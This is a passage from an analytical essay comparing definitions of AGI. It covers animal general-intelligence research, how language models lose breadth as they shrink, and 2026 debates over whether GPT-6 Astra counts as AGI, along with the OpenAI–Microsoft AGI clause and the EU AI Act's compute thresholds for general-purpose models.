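The essay is about the opposite mistake, setting the floor too high. Although it sounds like an ordinary human standard, "able to do anything a human can do on a computer" would require a machine to have the abilities of every genius at once, because some humans are Einsteins. People then conclude that AGI is far away because machines fall short of a standard that no human meets either. The author would rather use several terms, each with its own floor. The last column below is an estimate of who would pass.

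| Term in the essay | What the system must do | Which people would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average | Nearly everyone |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person, but possibly without long-term memory or perception | About half |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer | Probably fewer than half |
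| Weak artificial superintelligence | Do everything the best humans can do | Nobody |

Strong AGI may therefore break the essay's own rule. Many people who are about average overall cannot do at least one thing that the average person can, such as spell reliably or read a graph, so they would not qualify. To include most humans, a definition must either set its minimum below the human average or allow some gaps.

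Training people first would also let more of them pass. Another commenter points out that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a modest game. They suggest comparing the machine with a median person who has had a month's training in each task. The essay's author agrees in principle, and adds that the machine should receive whatever training a person would need, since no system could know an organisation's secret procedures in advance. This is still a human-level floor, but it applies to learning, as ARC Prize's definition does. Broad would fail it because most people would improve more than Broad after a month of chess lessons.

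Ordinary usage also gives some support to a lower minimum. We call infants and dogs intelligent without expecting them to hold a job. We may call an infant intelligent because of the adult she will become, but that doesn't explain why we call dogs intelligent. Still, someone who agrees that dogs are intelligent can expect a product advertised as AGI to write a decent business letter. A company that announced an AGI with the abilities of a dog would mislead its customers, even if it could defend calling the system artificial, general and intelligent.

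So it is reasonable to reserve the plain term "AGI" for systems at about the human level, at least in announcements and contracts. But this is a naming convention, which a qualifying word can get around, as in DeepMind's "Emerging AGI". It gives no reason to think that generality itself begins at the human level.

### Potential that nobody has seen

A structural definition can give a system credit for what it might learn later. A company could then present a program that has learned nothing and call it an AGI in its infancy, and no test of the program's present skills could prove the company wrong. A critic may say that if potential can't be observed, evaluators should count only performance and give little credit to a system that performs badly. Morris and colleagues come close to this argument when they prefer what evaluators can measure to claims about inner workings, but they do not use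 that preference to argue for a minimum level of performance, so this argument too is a reconstruction.

The example of human infants is a poor answer to it. We are confident that a baby will learn to talk because billions of babies have done so, and a new kind of machine has no such history.

A better answer is to teach the system something, which is how Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would test what they call *potential* generality. For example, an evaluator could give the company's program twenty unfamiliar games, with the same instructions and practice time for each, and see how many it learns. If it learns none, the company has no evidence for its claim. A program that learns the simplest level of all twenty has shown some breadth, even if a child would get much further. The need for verification therefore supports requiring some observed learning in several kinds of task, though the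 required level can be far below a human's.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, since a pupil may fail because the lessons were bad. Psychologists who study animals often face this problem, because a mouse that does nothing in a maze may be stupid, frightened or not hungry.

### General intelligence in animals

Researchers test mice with a standard set of five learning tasks. The mice learn to fear a signal, act in time to avoid something unpleasant, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and navigate in a pool of water. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed studies of this sort in many species. In most of them, animals that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The researchers summarised this pattern with a general factor like Spearman's *g* and reported how much of the variation in scores it explained.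 In people, such a factor typically explains about 40%.

| Animals | Number tested | Variation explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, most studies | 21 to 241 | 30–40% |
| Rhesus macaques, six tasks | 30 | 48% |
| Rhesus macaques, a subset of those tasks | 53 | 62% |
| Border collies | 68 | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% |
| Bowerbirds, two studies | 21 and 11 | 27.5% and 44% |

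These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first factor explains

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

of the variation. Five completely unrelated tests would still give 20%. If the correlations were 0.185, five tests would give about 35%, in the middle of the usual range for mice.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) found a positive average correlation across 555 pairs of abilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this "relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals". At the average correlation, if scores follow a normal distribution, an animal in the top half on one test has only about a 56% chance of being in the top half on another. The two reviews therefore seem to disagree more about what to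 conclude than about the size of the effect.

A factor can explain a sizable share of the variation even when there is hardly any general tendency for abilities to vary together. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a study of pheasants, the first component explained 35% of the variation in four abilities. But two of the six correlations between those abilities were negative, and the average correlation was only about 0.03.

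Results for great apes are mixed. According to Burkart and colleagues, Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found several separate factors but no general one in either species. Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor, and about half of the variation in it was heritable. The difference may be partly statistical, because Herrmann's team had sorted the tasks into domains beforehand. Their method found no general factor in the children either, so the result is weak evidence that chimpanzees have narrow minds.

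None of these figures measures how general a particular animal is. If a laboratory bred a hundred identical mice that all learned the five tasks equally well, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, although every mouse would have the same breadth. Conversely, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a population with a strong general factor can include a few very specialised individuals. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues make a related objection to the 2017 review in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), calling general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait".

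Burkart and colleagues describe evidence that partly validates the general factor in mice. A mouse's score on the factor predicts how well it searches a complicated maze and whether it can work out what a new item means by ruling out the familiar ones. Training the animals' working memory raised their scores. In a test of 43 mice, neither fearfulness nor physical ability explained the factor. The factor correlated with how much the mice explored, but a drug that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving learning. Researchers have done less of this validation in other species. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor in dogs as "only a statistical construct" until researchers validate it.

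For the question of a floor, it matters more that a single mouse can learn such different tasks at all. Burkart and colleagues contrast flexible learning with the routine of a digging wasp, which measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. If interrupted, the wasp has to start the sequence again. The wasp's routine is impressive, but the mouse can learn things that its ancestors never had to do. A human-level floor would put the mouse and the wasp in the same class, and we would need another word for the difference between them, though "general" seems a good word for it.

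Mice are still a limited example, because five basic learning tasks are a small sample of what a general learner might face. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, people are more likely to look for a rule, while other animals may rely more on learning by association. If mice succeed at the five tasks by association, their breadth may not extend to tasks that require finding a rule.

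### What language models lose when they shrink

Language models allow a closer comparison, because companies often release a model family in several sizes. If a smaller model could do everything a larger one does, but only at an easier level, it would be less capable but equally general. It would be less general as well if it were still good at some tasks but failed at others. Researchers have not directly measured which of these happens, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide indirect evidence.

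The clearest case of an even decline comes from a very narrow test. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained very small networks on artificial languages and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that could handle sentences of a given length and those that could not. This resembles a step on the success curve, but only for two tasks. Even networks that handled familiar sentence structures almost perfectly had some trouble with structures not seen in training.

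As ordinary language models get smaller, they lose knowledge and reasoning at different rates. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that knowledge keeps improving as models grow, whereas reasoning improves mainly between about one billion and eight billion parameters, largely because the bigger models overthink less. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also reports that knowledge rises more consistently with size within a model family, but treats this as a description rather than a law because larger models also differ in their data and design. If the pattern holds, a moderately smaller model loses mostly knowledge, while one well below eight billion parameters also loses a lot of reasoning.

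More time does not make up for the loss. In *StyleBench* (2025), small models often failed at hard problems well before they ran out of tokens, because their reasoning broke down, and more structured prompts did not help. Levin's search, by contrast, can solve harder problems whenever its budget grows. The small models also failed to follow instructions about answer format, sometimes when they had partly understood the task. This probably reduces generality more than failing at hard problems does, because the model loses points on easy tasks that it could otherwise do.

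*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) also found that large models performed more consistently across different kinds of conversation, although small models trained to reason wrote summaries as complete as those of large models without that training. Consistency within one kind of work is only a small part of generality, but the result fits the idea that small models have more gaps in their abilities.

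Large models also have gaps. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, small models outperformed large ones by an average of 28 percentage points. This could not happen if both groups were fully general. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because the researchers selected these problems by their results. But it is also plausible that the large models mostly failed by reasoning too much, since forcing them to be brief reversed the gap on two of the five benchmarks.

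Developers can make up for a model's small size by training it for one job. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved greatly when trained on the kind of reasoning their task required, and small models trained this way could match models more than ten times larger. A model with 32 billion parameters needed this training less because it could already interpret the documents it retrieved. Training a small model for one job makes commercial sense, but it moves the model closer to Deep. The Tiny Recursive Model is an extreme case of this approach.

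Today's small models therefore seem to be less broad than large ones, at least if evaluators hold both to the same standard. This doesn't show that breadth requires size, because developers usually want small models to match large ones as closely as possible on the same benchmarks. Few try to build a small model that does every easy task reliably, even if it fails at hard ones. A better test would give models of each size many kinds of task, graded by difficulty, and check whether the smaller models' success rates drop as steeply as the larger models', but at a lower difficulty.

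## What the definitions say of current large language models

The strongest language models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are hard to classify under nearly every definition of AGI. They take on a very wide range of tasks and do some of them better than almost any person, but most of their learning happens before anyone uses them. Developers adjust a model's *weights*, or parameters, during training and then usually leave them fixed, even when users correct the model.

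### The claim of 2023

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models much weaker than today's were already AGI. They compared ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run many kinds of program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had likewise achieved generality, and that later models would only improve on it.

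They listed five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input and output, and "instructability". Their argument relies mostly on the last. A model can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. For instance, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for examples. Earlier multitask systems could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for.

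This position only partly matches either camp. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a low standard of performance, since they admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and were not fit to practise law or medicine. But they also argued that how a system works is irrelevant if it passes a well-made test, and that anyone who finds the test too easy should improve it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, replied within about a week. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) compared the claim to Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve.

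### Holding machines to human standards

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published a fuller argument in *Nature* in 2026. They began from a common informal definition of AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They added that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person. Since no human is perfect or able to do everything, they argued, AGI need not be either.

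Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that current models have reached the middle tier, and that the highest can't be necessary for general intelligence because hardly any human reaches it.

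Critics point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took a year. Wang and Chollet would agree that the two are equally skilled at chess, but would call the faster learner more intelligent. In this reply, Chen and colleagues therefore assume the capability view instead of defending it.

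They also concede that present models rarely act until a user gives them a task. They argue that this doesn't matter, because the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that a general intelligence may have to form new goals when its situation changes. A system that only answered questions would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems, but it could still do well on most of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues chose.

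Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but they call a requirement for physical tasks anthropocentric when critics raise it. They could avoid the problem by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging machines by the behaviour we accept as evidence of intelligence in people. You can tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, unless you know that many people have been making imitation apples. Similarly, he argues, a good answer is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a computer, because we know the person has a human brain. This seems right as a point about evidence, but Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can behave well without being as big as Block's impossible table. That assumes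 language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

### Claims about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he believed that the company had reached AGI, but he did not use a definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No test could show that a model falls short of AGI in that spiritual sense. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, points out, however, that OpenAI's launch page did not declare Astra an AGI.

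Goldstuck compares the claim with OpenAI's charter. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the previous model had scored 18.1%. These are large improvements, but without human scores on the same tasks, the results don't show whether Astra outperforms people at most work, as the charter requires of AGI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. He gave no definition or further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). He had made the same claim in March, when a podcast host asked whether an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company would count (NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*). In August he said that AGI was already here "for many tasks", as Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang,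 "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* reports. That qualification makes the claim much easier to defend, but it would also let a narrow system such as Deep Blue count as an AGI "for chess".

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, mentions real interest rates as a possible check on such claims. If AI were about to cause explosive growth, economists would expect these rates to reflect it. This check could show what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but a system could satisfy Wang's definition, or even match an average adult, without affecting interest rates.

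### Denials

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra impressive and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has recommended for years. But he says outsiders don't know how robust this ability is. He suspects that Astra will do best where answers can be checked and will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He adds that, as far as he knows, no AI has done any of the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, bet on in 2024.

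Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. It adds that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. This is a fair objection to using the bet as a test of AGI, but it doesn't address the doubt about robustness. Marcus called his assessment very tentative and gave no evidence that Astra is fragile.

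When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this position after Astra achieved one. Its president, Greg Kamradt, still praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page for "how efficiently it learns". The two statements are compatible because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a few of them.

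Other company leaders also disagreed with Huang. According to Xataka, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said AGI was still far off, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was some years away. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis wants to reserve the term for a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability, and thinks people are weakening its meaning.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant. Yann LeCun answered that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data.

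One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) replied that the teenager has also had 17 years of training. That weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it, since few teenagers have spent much of that time driving. Driving falls outside Morris and colleagues' definition, which covers non-physical tasks, but it counts under ARC Prize's because it is a skill humans can acquire.

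OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said late in the year that AI had become mostly smarter than our smartest scientists, according to Channel 24's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. He predicted in December that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Neither statement is about generality. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be evidence of generality either, since Deep is also brilliant at finding proofs.

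### Finite, real-time and open?

Wang requires a system to adapt while being finite, working in real time and staying open to new tasks. A language model is finite, but he also wants the system to manage its own limits. One of these is the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Astra managed this limit in ARC Prize's Standard set-up, where it had to decide what to write down and carry forward during a game. It developed a shorthand that fitted the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of several moving parts into part of a line.

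Astra meets this condition only in part, because it doesn't manage all of its limits itself. A user or evaluator chooses its reasoning effort, and in the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software compresses long histories. NARS, by contrast, divides its own processing time between tasks.

Working in real time is harder for a language model. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because the game is turn-based and waits however long the model thinks. A company can serve a thousand customers at once by running many copies of a model, so no copy has to decide which customer matters most. An OpenAI video that Axios describes shows signs of something closer to what Wang wants. In it, Astra formatted a contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. But a demonstration chosen by the developer is weak evidence, and this one doesn't show whether Astra would settle for a rougher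 answer if a deadline were brought forward.

Language models do best on openness. They accept almost any request in words, including requests for tasks nobody had thought of before. Wang's condition rules out ignoring a request because it is unfamiliar. OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, but it does so because they are dangerous, so the restriction does not violate the condition. Thórisson might count the ability to work under such restrictions in a system's favour.

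### A clerk with a notebook

Whether a language model adapts depends on what we count as the system and how long we watch it. Suppose a shipping company uses a model to fill in customs forms. On Monday, somebody tells it that the port now requires the sender's tax number on every form. It fills in the rest of Monday's forms correctly, so it has learned something without any change to its weights. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it leaves the number out again.

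If the company gives the model a file for notes and shows it the file every morning, the lesson lasts. With tools, the model can also write a short program that adds the tax number automatically, which gives it a new skill that it doesn't have to work out again.

Astra did something similar in PRO-LONG, a set-up in which it could write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, it began with a program for finding a route. It later wrote programs for combat, for predicting where patrols would go, and for checking its predictions against the game. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because human testers had no such tools.

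Notes and programs don't supply everything that practice does. A clerk who has read ten thousand handwritten forms gets better at reading bad handwriting, often without being able to explain how. The model can record that one captain's sevens look like ones, but its general ability to read handwriting doesn't improve after training. After a few years, the file of notes may also be too long to read every morning, and the model will repeat old mistakes whenever it consults the wrong part.

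A language model doesn't fail Wang's definition just because its weights are fixed. The inference rules in NARS are fixed too, but new evidence can revise nearly all of its knowledge. Most of a language model's knowledge is in its fixed weights. A note can override a false belief whenever the model reads it, but the note doesn't change the weights, so the belief remains if the note is lost.

A developer can also train the next version on the previous version's mistakes. That improves the product, but Wang requires adaptation within one system's lifetime, and it is unclear whether the new version is the same system. If the developer updated a model every night using that day's work, Wang would have little reason to deny that it was adapting. Xu claims that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent during training but not during testing. Models that learn from their prompts complicate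 this claim, because they still adapt after training ends.

### How much learning happens after training

Some systems do change their own parameters after release. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main theme of that year's contest as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate program for one task. CompressARC is an extreme example, but it starts again on each puzzle, so it doesn't get better at puzzles over time.

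The Astra results give a clearer measure of how much a model can gain without changing its weights. ARC Prize compared the Standard set-up with the Provider Adapter, which gives the model a better memory, on 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that both had solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra finished about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. So better memory helped Astra win more games and also saved it from working out the same things repeatedly.

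Within a single game, ARC Prize observed an almost all-or-nothing pattern in the strongest models. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The improvement is more like suddenly seeing the trick to a puzzle than gradually getting better with practice.

In the Standard set-up, Astra's notes last for one game, so the results don't show whether playing fifty games would make it better at the next one. The repeated tests that Wang proposes could show this if the evaluator let the model keep all its notes and programs between tests.

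### Applying the definitions

The table applies nine standards to Broad, Deep, an average adult and a current large model. The adult column ignores that people are not artificial. The last column refers to a model like Astra, which has fixed weights but also has notes and tools. A question mark means the verdict is doubtful because the evidence is missing or the definition is unclear. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure degrees of generality and set no threshold for AGI, so their row gives a rating instead of a verdict.

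| Standard | Broad | Deep | Average adult | Current large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | No. It does nothing hard well | No. Its three subjects are a tiny part of all work | No. An average person doesn't outperform people at most jobs | Probably not (?). It does much office work, but human comparisons are missing |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | No. It is an Emerging AGI at best | No. It is superhuman but narrow | Probably not (?). Most adults never learn most specialised skills | Perhaps (?). It is strong at many tasks, but there is no agreed benchmark |
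| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | No. It fails calculus and harder reasoning | No. It scores almost nothing outside its subjects | Probably not (?). One missing ability is enough to fail | Probably not (?). GPT-5 scored 57%, and lasting memory remains a problem |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth by human standards | No. It has breadth without depth | No. It has depth without breadth | Yes. People are their standard example | Yes. It reaches their middle tier, and they don't require autonomy or a body |
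| ARC Prize: learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | No. It can't learn to play chess well | No. It can't learn anything new | Yes (?). Human learning sets the standard, but no one person can learn everything | Not shown (?). It learns unfamiliar games quickly, but they are a small sample of human skills |
| Wang: adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes (?). It learns, but it must also manage its resources in real time | No. Its abilities never change | Yes. People learn and set priorities throughout life | Partly (?). Notes let it adapt, but most of its knowledge is fixed |
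| Xu: adapts to an open environment with limited computation | Yes. It can learn any simple task | No. It accepts three kinds of task and doesn't learn | Yes. People cope with unfamiliar situations | Perhaps (?). It depends on whether notes and prompts count as adaptation |
| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | No. Science is too hard for it | No. Science is too varied for it | Perhaps not (?). Most adults could learn some research skills, but maybe not all | Unclear (?). It helps with research, but people usually choose the task |
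| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues: even success up to some difficulty | High. It can do all simple tasks after practice | Low. It fails easy tasks outside its subjects | Fairly high (?). People have gaps, and the result depends on the tasks | Uncertain (?). It may fail some easy tasks while solving very hard ones |

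## How companies and lawmakers have drawn the line

The parties to a contract and the officials who apply a law eventually have to decide whether a system meets a definition, even in doubtful cases that researchers can leave open. OpenAI and Microsoft accepted this problem in 2019, when they made part of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The European Union avoided it by regulating general-purpose models regardless of whether they match human abilities.

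### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* reports that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work" but did not specify which work counts or who measures it. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original condition as vague and says that OpenAI alone could declare it met.

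In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more exact test for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The agreement is secret, and the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

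This test is less exact than it looks, because somebody would have to estimate what a system is *able* to earn, not just count its profits. A narrow product can also earn billions, as Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated with the iPhone, and a very general system might fail the test because equally good rivals kept its price down. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because it kept Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI had systems that could pay the early investors in full.

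The companies changed the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced with those Microsoft (2026) announced.

| Matter | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it, then an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Runs to 2032 and includes models made after AGI, but is exclusive only until AGI | Runs to 2032, no longer exclusive |
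| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue to 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
| Selling OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Microsoft keeps exclusive rights to the programming interface until AGI | Allowed for all products |

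OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If the panel had verified AGI, those payments would have ended, which would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

Appointing outside experts addressed the concern that an interested party would decide whether AGI had been reached, but it did not settle what should count as AGI. The announcement did not include the experts' names or the definition they would apply. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition was unchanged, but they still did not publish it. If that definition was still the profit test, the panel would have needed expertise in forecasting earnings more than in assessing intelligence.

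Another part of the 2025 agreement used computation, which is easier to measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft would have to keep its models within computing limits. OpenAI said these limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

The 2026 announcement does not mention AGI, but it makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take this to mean that the clause is no longer in effect, and they are probably right. Siegler reports that when reporters asked Greg Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Ten months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel. Microsoft's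 access to research methods remains unclear because the 2026 announcement does not address it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also cautions that neither company has explained the changes or said whether the panel still has a role.

### A law without a human standard

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models". A model counts as one if it shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition does not compare models with people. The Act excludes models that developers use only for research or prototypes before putting them on the market.

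The definition needs no human-level threshold because of the duties that follow from it. A provider must document its model for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company that builds a homework tutor, a legal search tool or a travel agent on the model needs to know the model's weaknesses, whether or not it is as able as a person. A human-level threshold would exempt less able models, whose weaknesses matter most to these companies.

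The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks a model must handle or what counts as competent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concluded that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and used an indicator that a provider can check before testing anything. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can either produce text or speech or turn a written description into images or video. The guidelines give language a special place because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

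The threshold comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A model of that size trained on two trillion tokens, still a large amount of text, would stay well below the threshold.

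The Commission first proposed 10²², according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission raised the figure to 10²³ after deciding that the models below that level in its list of examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had built them only for research. The tenfold increase therefore reflected a judgement about which developers the law should cover, not new evidence about when models become general.

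The guidelines give examples of cases where the indicator can be misleading. Each model below does only the work described, and all but one took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold.

| Example | Does it meet the indicator? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Text model trained with 10²² operations that cannot do many tasks | No | No |
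| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No |
| Writing music and lyrics from a description | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No, because of what it produces | No |
| Modelling the weather | No, because of what it produces | No |

The legal test is thus still what a model can do, and computation is only an indicator, which the European Commission calls an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. Deep would fall outside the category however much computation went into it, because three subjects are not a wide range.

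### A small model with a wide range

Conversely, a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose in the exceptional case that it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently. If Broad had taken only 10²¹ operations to train, it would have the breadth, so its status would depend on what "competently" means. It would qualify if the word means completing simple tasks reliably, but not if it means working to a professional standard.

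The recital supports the lower standard because it treats models with a billion parameters as competent at a wide range of tasks, even though many models of that size are far below human level at most of what they do. A lawyer could still object that Broad has to practise a task before it can perform it, so a new copy is not yet capable of much. The Commission's guidelines do not settle either point. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

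A small model with broad abilities might escape notice, because a provider who saw that it fell below the threshold might not check further. This may become more common if developers learn to train capable models with less computation. The European Commission says it may change its approach as technology develops and may eventually use benchmarks. In April 2026, its *General FAQ* still gave the threshold as 10²³, with exceptions for models above and below it.

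A second threshold concerns capability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. For this threshold, the Act compares a model with the most advanced models rather than with people. Lawmakers have thus separated generality from capability, much as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did in 2021. Broad could be general-purpose without posing systemic risk. The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so they could not cover Deep even if its knowledge of proteins were dangerous, though other parts of the Act might still cover products that used it.

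Neither threshold helps to decide whether a leading model is AGI. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate, together they would pass the first threshold in about 42 minutes and the second in about three days. A provider's legal duties would be the same whether or not its president called the model AGI. Whether the company has released the model matters more, because the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out.

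### Testing generality directly

The Commission's research centre asked outside experts how officials could test for generality without relying on computation. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a model in four areas: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The method uses the difficulty scales of Zhou and colleagues to give the model a level in each area. Hernández-Orallo is one of the report's four authors. The report does not represent the Commission's position.

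To reach a verdict, officials would have to combine the four levels and choose a pass mark. Burden and colleagues compare several ways of combining the levels but leave the choice to policymakers. That choice can change which model ranks higher. For example, a model with levels of 4, 4, 4 and 1 has a higher average than one with 2.5 in every area, but a lower minimum.

| Way of averaging | Uneven model | Even model |
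|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean | 2.83 | 2.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.29 | 2.5 |

With a pass mark of 2.4, the even model passes under all three methods, while the uneven model passes under the first two and fails under the third. Officials who cared most about gaps would choose the harmonic mean, because a single low level reduces it more.

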